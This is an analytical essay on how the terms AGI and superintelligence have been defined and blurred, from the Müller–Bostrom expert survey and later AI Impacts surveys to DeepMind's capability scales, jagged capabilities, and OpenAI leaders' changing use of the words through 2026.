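# AGI and superintelligence: how the boundary between the two terms was drawn and blurred

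## The two terms and the expert survey that separated them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at about the human level. Definitions differ on how wide the range has to be and which humans to compare it with. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI far beyond that level. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) repeats a tentative definition from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which a superintelligence is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...".

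The ambition behind AGI is much older than the label. In 1955 the researchers who proposed the Dartmouth workshop, the founding event of AI, conjectured that a precise enough description of any feature of intelligence would let a machine simulate it. Promises of general human-level AI within a few decades soon followed. Most of the field later settled on narrower scientific and engineering problems. By 2012 only a small minority still pursued general AI directly, and they were the ones who typically used the label "artificial general intelligence", so the term was associated with that group as well as with its goal.

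The idea of an intelligence explosion connects the two terms. Humans can build AI, so an AI of roughly human ability could build a somewhat better one, which could build a better one still, and so on. The mathematician I. J. Good put forward a version of this argument in the 1960s. If it is right, AGI is a stage on the way to superintelligence, perhaps a short one. Otherwise, AI might stay near the human level for a long time. Anyone who wants to ask experts how long the step from AGI to superintelligence would take needs to define the two terms separately.

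### How Müller and Bostrom drew the line

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, philosophers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, put the question to experts in 2012 and 2013. They published a short report in 2014 and the full chapter in 2016. They invited 549 people from four groups: participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two AGI conferences in Oxford in December 2012, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. They counted 170 replies, but the number of individuals may be a little lower because some people belonged to more than one group and their replies counted once for each.

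Müller and Bostrom did not ask experts when "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) would arrive, because they thought a term already in circulation would associate the questionnaire with particular groups or opinions. For the same reason, they avoided "singularity", "cognitive system" and even "artificial intelligence". They also rejected "human-level intelligence", which they thought was elusive and provoked resistance. Instead, they coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and defined it by behaviour, regardless of how the machine works or whether it thinks. A machine has HLMI if it can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

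Müller and Bostrom later asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, and to estimate the probability of AI that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" within 2 years of that point and within 30 years. (The online form had "any human" where the chapter has "every human".) The question did not contain the word "superintelligence", which Müller and Bostrom applied to such AI when they reported the answers.

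A definition of this type has to specify three things. Its *breadth* is the share of tasks, professions or domains on which the AI must perform. Its *comparison group* is the set of humans the AI is measured against. Its *margin* is whether the AI must match or exceed them, and by how much. Müller and Bostrom used the same breadth, most professions, for both HLMI and superintelligence. For superintelligence, they raised the comparison group from a typical human to every human, which in practice means the best living practitioner of each profession, and the margin from "at least as well" to "greatly surpasses".

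Superintelligence in this survey need not be any more general than HLMI. The survey's definition is therefore less demanding than the one in Bostrom's book, which requires superiority in virtually all domains. An AI that far outperforms every human in 60% of professions but does poorly in the rest, such as teaching and diplomacy, would meet the survey's definition but not the book's.

### What the experts answered

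Assuming that science continues without major disruption, the median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance of existing by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The median probability that superintelligence would follow was 10% within 2 years of HLMI and 75% within 30 years.

The means were 19% and 62%. For the 2-year horizon a few high answers pulled the mean above the median, and for the 30-year horizon a minority of low answers pulled it below. With a standard deviation of 35 percentage points on the 30-year question, it is hard to speak of a consensus. The four groups also disagreed with one another:

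| Group | Replies | HLMI: median year for a 50% chance | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI (median) | Within 30 years (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

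The 75% in the bottom row largely reflects the answers from the AGI conferences, which supplied 42% of the replies and had a median of 90%. The other three groups' medians all fell between 50% and 60%. The AGI group also strongly influenced the date of HLMI, as its median was 2040 and no other group's was earlier than 2048. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) objected to this mix because only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts by citations. Those 29 put the chance of reaching superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI at 50%. Müller and Bostrom had kept the phrase "artificial general intelligence" out of the questionnaire to avoid associating the survey with a particular camp, but the largest block of their answers came from that camp.

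### Why 2040 plus 30 is not 2070

Adding the survey's 30-year horizon for superintelligence to its 2040 date for HLMI does not produce a forecast of superintelligence by 2070. The median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of existing by 2040, and so thought it equally likely that HLMI would still not exist by then. Müller and Bostrom set the 30-year horizon in the question, and respondents estimated only the probability that superintelligence would arrive within 30 years of HLMI.

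Consider a single respondent who gives 50% to HLMI by 2040 and 75% to superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI. In the cases where HLMI arrives by 2040, the 30 years have run out by 2070 at the latest. So:

P(superintelligence by 2070) ≥ P(HLMI by 2040) × P(superintelligence within 30 years, given HLMI by 2040) = 0.50 × 0.75 = 0.375

This respondent must accept a chance of at least 37.5%. The chance could be higher, because the multiplication leaves out cases such as HLMI arriving in 2050 and superintelligence following ten years later. The same calculation with the 90% date gives at least 67.5% by 2105. If one draws a straight line between the 2040 and 2075 estimates, the minimum does not pass 50% until around 2085.

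The calculation assumes that the 75% respondents gave on the condition that HLMI arrives at some point also holds if it arrives early. But someone who is sure that HLMI will come eventually might put the chance of superintelligence within 30 years of it at 60% if HLMI arrives by 2040 and at 90% if it arrives later. The average is still 75%, but the minimum for 2070 falls to 30%.

The 37.5% also describes a hypothetical respondent who gave the median answer on both HLMI and superintelligence. Those answers may have come from different people, and multiplying the medians of two questions does not necessarily give the median of the products. Müller and Bostrom put the raw answers online, so one could do the multiplication for each respondent.

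### Weak points of the survey

In their abstract, Müller and Bostrom give probabilities for the arrival of HLMI and for a bad outcome, but none for the step from HLMI to superintelligence. They write that experts expect that systems "will move on to superintelligence in less than 30 years". The median of 75% gives that claim some support, but the mean of 62% gives it less, and the most-cited authors, at 50%, had no expectation either way. The chapter's closing pages also treat HLMI loosely, describing it as "overall human ability", which is close to the notion the new term was meant to exclude. However, Müller and Bostrom also write there that they wanted to gauge perceptions and that readers should take the results with some grains of salt.

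Only 31% of the people Müller and Bostrom invited replied, with rates ranging from 10% in the Greek association to 65% at the AGI conferences. Sceptics may have been less likely to reply. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI who had given a keynote at the 2011 conference, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. To check for this bias, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and pressed them by email. Only three answered, and their answers gave no sign that non-respondents would have predicted a later date for HLMI, but Müller and Bostrom concede that three people are too few to settle the matter. They also left the AGI group out of the check, though they already thought it looked biased in the opposite direction.

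The wording is a bigger problem for the boundary. Müller and Bostrom admit that they should have specified "most". It could mean 51% of professions or 95%. It could also mean the professions in which most people work. An AI that handled shop work, driving and office administration might cover much of that employment but only a small share of any list of professions. The survey used "most" to describe both HLMI and superintelligence, so both descriptions are vague, and respondents could have read the word differently for each.

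One expert replied that they could not say what a "typical human" is. Read literally, the phrase sets a very low standard for skilled work such as surgery, which a typical human cannot perform at all. Müller and Bostrom presumably meant a typical surgeon.

### The later surveys and a higher "human level"

In 2016 a second team, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) kept the term HLMI but changed its definition. Under the new definition, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The team started from the earlier survey's definition and wanted to capture the common notions of "human-level AI" and "general AI". They describe their definition as "more demanding" than the earlier one.

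This definition is more demanding on every comparable point. It covers every task instead of most professions, and it requires machines to be "better" and cheaper than humans instead of "at least as well". It also replaces "typical human" with "human workers", which is no more precise but at least refers to people who do the job. In the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the definition also excluded tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and concerned feasibility, not adoption.

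The follow-up question also changed. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), from AI Impacts, the research group that runs the series, places it under the heading "Probability of superintelligence". Respondents assume that HLMI will exist and give the chance of AI that is "vastly better than humans at all professions", which the survey explains as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". Under this definition of HLMI, machines already do everything better than workers, so a large enough fall in running costs would by itself turn HLMI into superintelligence, whereas Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does not consider price.

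In 2016, the median answers were 10% within two years and 50% within thirty. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 10% and 60% for both 2022 and 2023. The thirty-year figures are lower than the 75% in the 2012–2013 survey, but this may not reflect a change of mind, because the later surveys used different start and end points and sampled a different population. The 2016 answers are very close to the 5% and 50% given by the most-cited authors in the earlier survey, which suggests that the mix of respondents explains much of the difference.

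Other teams set thresholds in between. Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked when AI could do various percentages of human tasks at or above a typical human's level. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, used HLMI for "human-level machine intelligence" and made both of the vague terms from 2012 more precise. They defined "most" as more than 90% of economically relevant tasks and the typical human as the median person paid to do the task.

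| Survey | Term | Breadth | Comparison group | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | HLMI | most professions | a typical human | at least as well |
| Müller and Bostrom | superintelligence | most professions | every human | greatly surpasses |
| Zhang and colleagues | human-level machine intelligence | over 90% of economically relevant tasks | the median human paid to do the task | better |
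| Grace and colleagues | HLMI | every task | human workers | better and cheaper |
| AI Impacts | superintelligence | all professions | humans | vastly more capable or vastly cheaper |

Survey forecasts can differ by decades depending on whether the question is about tasks or occupations. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about HLMI, which covers all tasks, and others about the "full automation of labor", which covers all occupations. In 2023 the aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues do not know why they aren't. The gap may be a framing effect, or it may come from the questions about particular jobs that preceded the one about all occupations.

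This makes it risky to compare dates from different surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of the field, lists the Müller–Bostrom survey and the Grace surveys together as sources on AGI-related milestones. The 2047 date from 2023 is for a much harder milestone than the 2040 median from 2012–2013, although the two look like similar estimates of the same event.

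AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024. Katja Grace writes in the organization's October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the questions have stayed almost entirely identical between rounds. A newer AI Impacts report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appears to cover the 2024 round, and its subtitle includes the words "sooner than we thought".

By then the standard for "human-level" had risen considerably. Grace and colleagues use the heading "human-level performance" for AI that outperforms humans across all activities. The 2012 conditions can no longer be placed in order below that standard. An AI that greatly surpassed every human in most professions, but could not do the remaining ones, would be a superintelligence for Müller and Bostrom but not yet HLMI for Grace and colleagues.

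## Where a threshold between AGI and superintelligence could lie

The survey definitions cannot be put in a single order because they differ in both how many tasks an AI can do (generality) and how well it does them (level of performance). Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, uses two examples to show that these are independent. A pocket calculator beats every human at arithmetic but can do nothing else, while the first large language models were barely articulate but could be asked about almost anything. The "general" in AGI refers to generality and the "super" in superintelligence refers to level of performance, so the words themselves do not make one a later stage of the other.

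Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, takes the "general" in AGI literally. In 2023 he and Peter Norvig argued that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. He told Musser that many people who say "AGI" today mean what he would call ASI, or something else, such as consciousness. If he is right, some of the people arguing about whether AGI exists agree on how general current models are and disagree only about how capable a system must be to count as AGI.

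Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term "AGI", and other early AGI researchers expected machines to reach the human level and then surpass it, since they saw no reason to think humans are the pinnacle of intelligence. "The human level is an arbitrary point," he says. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that there is no such point, because people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools that performing "at the level of a human" has no fixed meaning. This is a good reason to keep "human-level" out of a mathematical theory of intelligence, but it matters less in practice, where researchers can give an AI and a sample of people the same test and report who was in the sample.

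### The "Levels of AGI" scale

A group at Google DeepMind built a scale on comparisons of this kind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, sort AI into narrow and general, and then rate how well it performs:

| Level | Minimum performance | Name for a general AI at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Emerging AGI |
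| 2 | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Competent AGI |
| 3 | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Expert AGI |
| 4 | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Exceptional AGI (originally "Virtuoso") |
| 5 | better than 100% of humans | ASI |

A general AI can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Its performance is compared with that of adults who have the relevant skill, so its written English is compared only with that of people fluent in English. An AI is rated at a given level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, even if it is much better at some of them. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI because they were Competent at short essays and simple coding but not at most other tasks.

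Definitions of AGI range from level 1 to level 4 on this scale, so two people could agree on everything a particular AI can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's usage belongs at level 1. Several well-known definitions fit level 2, including that of Shane Legg, who helped coin the term. Morris and colleagues put the definition in OpenAI's charter, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, at level 4.

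ASI on this scale has the same breadth as AGI and must outperform every human. It can do so by any amount, whereas the definitions in the expert survey and Bostrom's book both require it to be "greatly" better. The standard is still very high, because no human is the best at more than a few things. But the scale uses percentiles of human performance, which stop at the best human, so it cannot separate an AI slightly above that point from one vastly above it.

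The top of the scale is also hard to test. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Morris, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. They propose giving an AI and a large sample of people the same tasks and reporting the share of people the AI beats on each faculty. Their strongest profile requires the 99th percentile on all ten. They considered requiring the best score in the sample instead, but the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. They also note that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability. Both problems apply to testing whether an AI is "better than 100% of humans".

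Burnell and colleagues also want a different sample from the one in the 2023 scale. Theirs would be a representative group of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education, whether or not they have the skill being tested. The 50th percentile of that group is a much lower bar for programming than the 50th percentile of programmers.

Breadth is the weaker half of the 2023 scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized the division into "narrow" and "general" and proposed five levels of generality for AI agents. Morris and colleagues also do not specify what share of tasks a general AI has to master. They expect it to be very high but probably not 100%, which is only slightly more specific than Müller and Bostrom's "most".

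### "From AGI to ASI"

In June 2026, another Google DeepMind group, which includes Legg, published *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which it has since revised. The report uses "AGI" for an AI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It equates this with Competent AGI, but the two differ on skilled work. The median human cannot read an X-ray, while a Competent AGI has to read one as well as the median person who can. Müller and Bostrom's "typical human" had the same problem.

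Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to outperform groups comparable to an entire specialized research field or a large corporation. It would have to reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it would need perhaps a tenth of the time or less. For 20,000 experts, that means exceeding the results of 200,000 person-years in one year. The ASI would have to do this on "virtually all tasks and domains of human activity", which excludes systems such as AlphaGo that are superhuman in one domain.

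They compare ASI with groups because a single ASI may consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and it is hard to say whether those copies are one AI or many. If an ASI only had to outperform individuals, a large enough group of human-level AIs might qualify through numbers alone. Requiring an ASI to outperform groups sets a higher bar, which avoids having to decide how to count the copies.

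The threshold limits humans to 2010 technology because better tools and education make people more capable, so "better than humans" is a moving target. At the extreme, humans could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and having it do the task. Ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough to build one. Genewein and colleagues also considered calling an AI an ASI once adding a large group of humans to it no longer improves the result. They rejected this "human obsolescence" test partly because it sets a potentially much higher bar, and partly because people might take it to mean that humans had become useless, even though humans would still be needed to get results that humans want.

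All these numbers are illustrative. Genewein and colleagues see intelligence as a continuum and do not think the exact location of either threshold matters much. They base this on the Legg–Hutter score, a theoretical measure of intelligence. An agent's score is its average performance on every task that a computer could in principle set and grade, with simpler tasks counting for more. This scale has no natural dividing line at the human level or anywhere above it, except the theoretical maximum, which no real computer can reach. So it is enough for their purposes that an ASI would score much higher than an AGI.

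This is a good argument that intelligence has no built-in boundary between AGI and superintelligence. It is less useful for classifying an actual AI, since nobody can test an agent on every computable task, and Genewein and colleagues write that they do not use the score literally. The score is also an average, so two AIs with the same score could have opposite strengths.

The gap between their two definitions is wide. An AI that worked at the level of a human expert in medicine, law, engineering and most other fields, but no higher, would be well past their AGI and far short of their ASI. Genewein and colleagues say that such an AI would arguably be "a form of artificial superintelligence", but they don't name it because their report does not need a name for it. On the 2023 scale it would be an Expert or Exceptional AGI. An AI that beat every individual human, but not a large organization,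 would also fall into the gap, although the 2023 scale calls it ASI. The gap matters because Morris and colleagues expected many of the concerns about existential risk to emerge at the Exceptional and ASI levels.

### Jagged capabilities

AI has so far improved at different rates on different tasks, which makes a threshold harder to place. Toner's October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* described models from the year before that answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly but struggled to tell whether the lines in a picture crossed once or twice. Researchers call such capabilities *jagged* because tasks that seem about equally hard to people can be very easy for an AI or beyond it.

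*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) measures how unevenly an AI performs across tasks. It converts the AI's score on each task into the number of human standard deviations above or below the human average, capped at 3 in either direction. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these converted scores. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was better on both and more even, scoring 2.29 and 0.47 above the average, for an index of 0.91.

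Two tasks can only illustrate the method, and the example mixes comparison groups. The mathematics baseline comes from strong competitors and the puzzle baseline from a broader group. Even a measure of unevenness depends on which humans are used for comparison. Against ordinary adults, Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably have reached the cap in mathematics, and its index would have been about 2.0.

In the 2026 paper, Morris and colleagues keep the levels of AGI but describe a level as the floor of an AI's abilities, with spikes of higher ability above it. They think an AI with such uneven abilities could transform society long before its floor reaches AGI. That would make the level a poor guide to an AI's effect on the world, although predicting that effect is one of the main reasons people want to know the level.

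Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology draws a stronger conclusion in a 2026 essay. If AI had progressed smoothly, it might have met all the common definitions of AGI at about the same time, and their differences would hardly have mattered. With jagged capabilities, there could be "big gaps" between the dates when it meets them. Suppose one definition requires human-level performance on any six of ten tasks, and another requires it on all ten. If AI masters the tasks one after another over a year, it meets the two definitions a few months apart. If it masters one task every two years, it meets them eight years apart.

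Toner compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud. When all AI was narrow, the term was useful for referring to something much more capable and general, and the details were unimportant. The best systems are now inside the cloud, past some definitions and well short of others, so listeners can no longer tell what a speaker means by the word. She thinks "superintelligence" is just as fuzzy but still useful because it is further away, by which she means very different from today's AI. She leaves open how soon it might arrive.

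Toner's argument depends on jaggedness lasting, and she gives several reasons why it might. Training works best on tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. Some jobs depend on knowledge that nobody can paste into a model, like which colleague to call when a university's finance system breaks. Others involve physical work or opponents who are trying to make the AI fail. But an AI that automated AI research might repair its own weaknesses, and Toner accepts that this could happen, as do Morris and colleagues in their 2026 paper. Even so, people would be using the terms throughout the jagged period before then.

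### A worked example

An AI could excel at mathematics but be clumsy with a robot body. Its mathematical ability has real precedents in the 2026 AI results listed by Genewein and colleagues, which include a proof of finite-time blowup for the forced Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard certain logic problems are for computers. In this hypothetical case, the AI can steer a humanoid robot through simple household tasks but fails in four attempts out of ten.

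Suppose also that this one AI could produce all of the proofs. How it fares depends on the definition:

| Definition | Do the humanoid tasks count? | Does the AI qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, HLMI | yes, through manual professions | depends on the other professions and on what "most" means |
| Müller and Bostrom, superintelligence | yes, through manual professions | only if it also greatly surpasses everyone in most other professions |
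| Grace and colleagues, HLMI | yes | no, if human workers are more reliable at even one of the tasks |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI | no | depends on the other cognitive tasks |
| Morris and colleagues, ASI | no | only if it also beats everyone at most other cognitive tasks |
| Genewein and colleagues, AGI | no, if they are physical tasks | depends on the other cognitive tasks |
| Genewein and colleagues, ASI | apparently yes | no |

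However good the AI is at mathematics, that alone does not satisfy any of these definitions, because they all require breadth and mathematics is one profession or one group of cognitive tasks. Under the 2023 scale, the AI might count as a superhuman narrow system, like the protein-folding program AlphaFold.

Taken alone, though, the mathematical results come surprisingly close to the most demanding threshold in the table. Hardly anyone can test an AI against a research field working for ten years. Famous open problems are an exception, because mathematicians had already worked on some of them for decades without solving them. The test is imperfect because those mathematicians did not work as one coordinated group of tens of thousands, and an ASI would have to outperform such a group reliably, not just on the problems it happened to solve.

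The trouble with the humanoid matters only under some definitions. Genewein and colleagues limit AGI to cognitive tasks, but their ASI covers all human activity. Taken literally, these definitions allow an AI that is clumsy with a robot body to count as an AGI, but its clumsiness could keep it from being an ASI. Genewein and colleagues may not have intended this, since they leave progress in robotics outside the scope of their report.

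Steering a humanoid may not even count as a physical task. Burnell and colleagues list motor control, including control of robotic actuators, under the cognitive faculty of "generation". Under their scheme, a poor result with the humanoid would lower the AI's cognitive profile by an amount that depends on how the scores within a faculty are combined. Toner points out that people used to define AGI as AI that can do everything a human can, but in recent years have narrowed the definition to cognitive tasks. She considers this a huge difference. The line between cognitive and physical tasks is also blurry in ordinary jobs. An event planner can do most of the work from a computer, but probably does it better after walking through the venue.

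### Is the disagreement a sign that the idea was empty?

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues that "AGI" has been a meaningful term despite its vagueness. He compares it to the destination of a drive to the Bay Area, which is clear enough from far away. The travellers will disagree more about exactly where they are going as they get closer, but this does not show that they had no destination. A driver leaving New York can head west for days before it matters whether "the Bay Area" means San Francisco or San Jose.

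Irving's comparison is a good answer to the charge that the term is empty, and Toner would accept much of it, since she also thinks the term was more useful in the past. But the term is still too vague to use once AI is close to the threshold. Someone who asks whether an AI is AGI needs to specify the tasks, the humans it is compared with and the margin, just as someone who asks whether the car has arrived needs to name a town.

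The vagueness of "AGI" is a particular problem when measuring the time from AGI to superintelligence, because that time may be short compared with the gap between when different readings of "AGI" are met. If AI satisfies different readings of "most professions" five years apart, Müller and Bostrom's question about superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI still makes reasonable sense, but the answer to their 2-year question depends mainly on which reading is used.

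## How company leaders and governments changed their use of the words

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Readers can compare the company leaders' later statements with this fixed definition. "Most economically valuable work" is vague in the same way as "most professions" in Müller and Bostrom's expert survey, though it counts work by its economic value. Because the systems must "outperform" humans, an AI that only equalled people at their jobs would not qualify as AGI, but it would have counted as HLMI in the survey.

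How far the charter's definition goes beyond human parity depends on which humans it means. A system would only have to be slightly better than the ordinary person in each job if that is the comparison, but if "humans" means everyone in the job, the definition is close to the one for superintelligence in Müller and Bostrom's survey, without the word "greatly". Morris and colleagues chose a demanding reading when they placed the charter's definition at the 99th percentile of skilled adults. The charter also requires systems to be highly autonomous, which Müller and Bostrom did not mention.

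People change this definition when they repeat it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, paraphrased it as a system that can do all economically valuable work as well as or better than humans. That version covers more work but only requires the system to match humans. OpenAI's own *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines the term differently, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work or autonomy.

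OpenAI's promise to help a rival also depends on the charter's definition. If a safety-conscious rival came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. But a company that wanted to keep competing could read "most" or "humans" in the definition more strictly and conclude that its rival was still far from AGI.

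### A second threshold above AGI

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever described superintelligence in *Governance of superintelligence* as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed experts in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. Genewein and colleagues later also used large organizations as a comparison group.

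They wanted the threshold for a policy under which an international body, similar to the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would oversee the most capable projects. Companies could develop models below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits. They warned against applying the stricter standards to technology far below that threshold, which could have happened if ordinary AI were called "superintelligence".

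Six weeks later OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling superintelligence. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), explains in a footnote that it refers to superintelligence rather than AGI "to stress a much higher capability level". The team planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI that does safety research, and then run it on vast amounts of computing power to work out how to control something much smarter. This plan depended on a gap between AGI and superintelligence, because if AI went from below the human level to far above it in a few weeks, there would be little time to use such a researcher.

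The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, described AGI as a matter of breadth when it explained the announcement in its newsletter. The word "general" does suggest breadth, but the footnote is about the level of capability, and the charter requires AGI to outperform people as well as cover most work.

By the end of 2024, Altman was describing AGI as a smaller event. In December remarks quoted by TIME, he said it would come sooner than most people think and "matter much less". The world would go on "in mostly the same way", with a "long continuation" from AGI to superintelligence. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's charter. Systems that outperformed humans at most valuable work would change a great deal unless employers adopted them very slowly. In the charter, OpenAI expected broad effects on society even before AGI. Altman may have expected slow adoption or had a weaker AGI in mind.

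The next month Altman wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" and was beginning to aim beyond that, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". His only explanation of the term was that superintelligent tools could speed up science well past what people can do on their own. Later that January Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, spoke at the White House launch of Stargate, a data-centre project with OpenAI. He said that AGI was coming very soon, but that the goal was the superintelligence after it.

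### Altman's statements, side by side

By August 2025 Altman had turned against the word. Asked about GPT-5, he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". He said rapid advances had made the concept harder to define, according to the network's story, which Newsio republished as *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI...* (2025). Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, described the same change across the industry. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, also dislikes the term.

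Altman went further on the Big Technology Podcast in December 2025. According to Windows Central, he said that "we never defined" AGI and proposed that everyone agree it "kinda went whooshing by". "Okay, fine, we built AGIs," he said. OpenAI had defined AGI in its charter, in the first paragraph after the introduction. He may have meant that the field never agreed on a definition, which is true.

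He then offered a test for superintelligence: a system that does a better job than any person as President of the United States, chief executive of a major company or head of a very large laboratory. As in the expert survey, the AI is compared with everyone, but it only has to be better, not greatly better. The three jobs draw on many abilities, so an AI that passed would probably be very general, but it could still fall short of Bostrom's "virtually all domains". The test would also be hard to run, because nobody can give the same presidency to a person and an AI and compare the results, and part of a president's success comes from people accepting the president's authority.

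That same month, in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Altman wrote that the company was "almost certain to build superintelligence" within another ten years. The subtitle still refers to "the path toward AGI", although AGI was described on the podcast as already in the past.

In a Forbes profile, Sam Altman first said that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", according to *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. A few days later, he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and said that AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs.

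OpenAI was using the term "AGI" less in its official writing. The term appears twelve times in the company's charter. In *Our principles*, a longer document from April, Altman (2026) used it twice and "superintelligence" once. He did not repeat the charter's definition of AGI or its promise to stop competing with a rival that is close to AGI. Instead, he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on safety problems before going further.

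Altman continued to make bold claims in interviews. In July 2026, he said on another podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity" (Fortune, 2026), the point at which AI starts to advance too fast for people to foresee the results. In August, he gave TIME an interview that Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026) summarized as an estimate that OpenAI would declare AGI achieved internally by December. Days later, on the Sources podcast, he called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

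Within nine months, Altman had said both that OpenAI had built AGI and that it would reach AGI by the end of 2026. The two claims are compatible if the first used a less demanding definition of AGI than the second. He may also think the word is useless but still answer when journalists ask about it. Because he didn't state a breadth, comparison group and margin for either claim, nobody can tell whether he changed his view of the technology or only his use of the word.

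### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Brockman ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He also told reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces, though he had once expected a single big moment. One would expect such a gradual arrival from jagged capabilities, which are strong in some tasks and weak in others.

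When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman did not say yes. He replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Altman had also used the word "spiritual" to take back his own claim in Forbes.

Brockman had been similarly loose with the term in a conversation recorded before the launch, which Thompson (2026) published as *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. According to a Chinese summary by Bu (2026) for the financial site Wallstreetcn, he said that one of three models (the previous one, Astra or the next one) would cross most people's threshold for AGI. His prediction is as much about how people will use the word as about the model.

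Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, connected Brockman's claim to the charter's definition and listed Astra's launch results. Astra scored 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes per task. These results are strong, but they do not show whether Astra met the definition, because they do not compare it with the people who do most of the economy's valuable work. Mia Glaese, an OpenAI researcher, expected people to delegate much more complex work to Astra while "directing the work at a much higher level". Whether that counts as "highly autonomous" depends on how much direction people still have to give.

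Toby Walsh told Information Age he was sure there were trivial things an eight-year-old can do that Astra can't. He was judging Astra against all human cognitive abilities. Hardly anyone pays for such things, so Walsh could be right even if Astra outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

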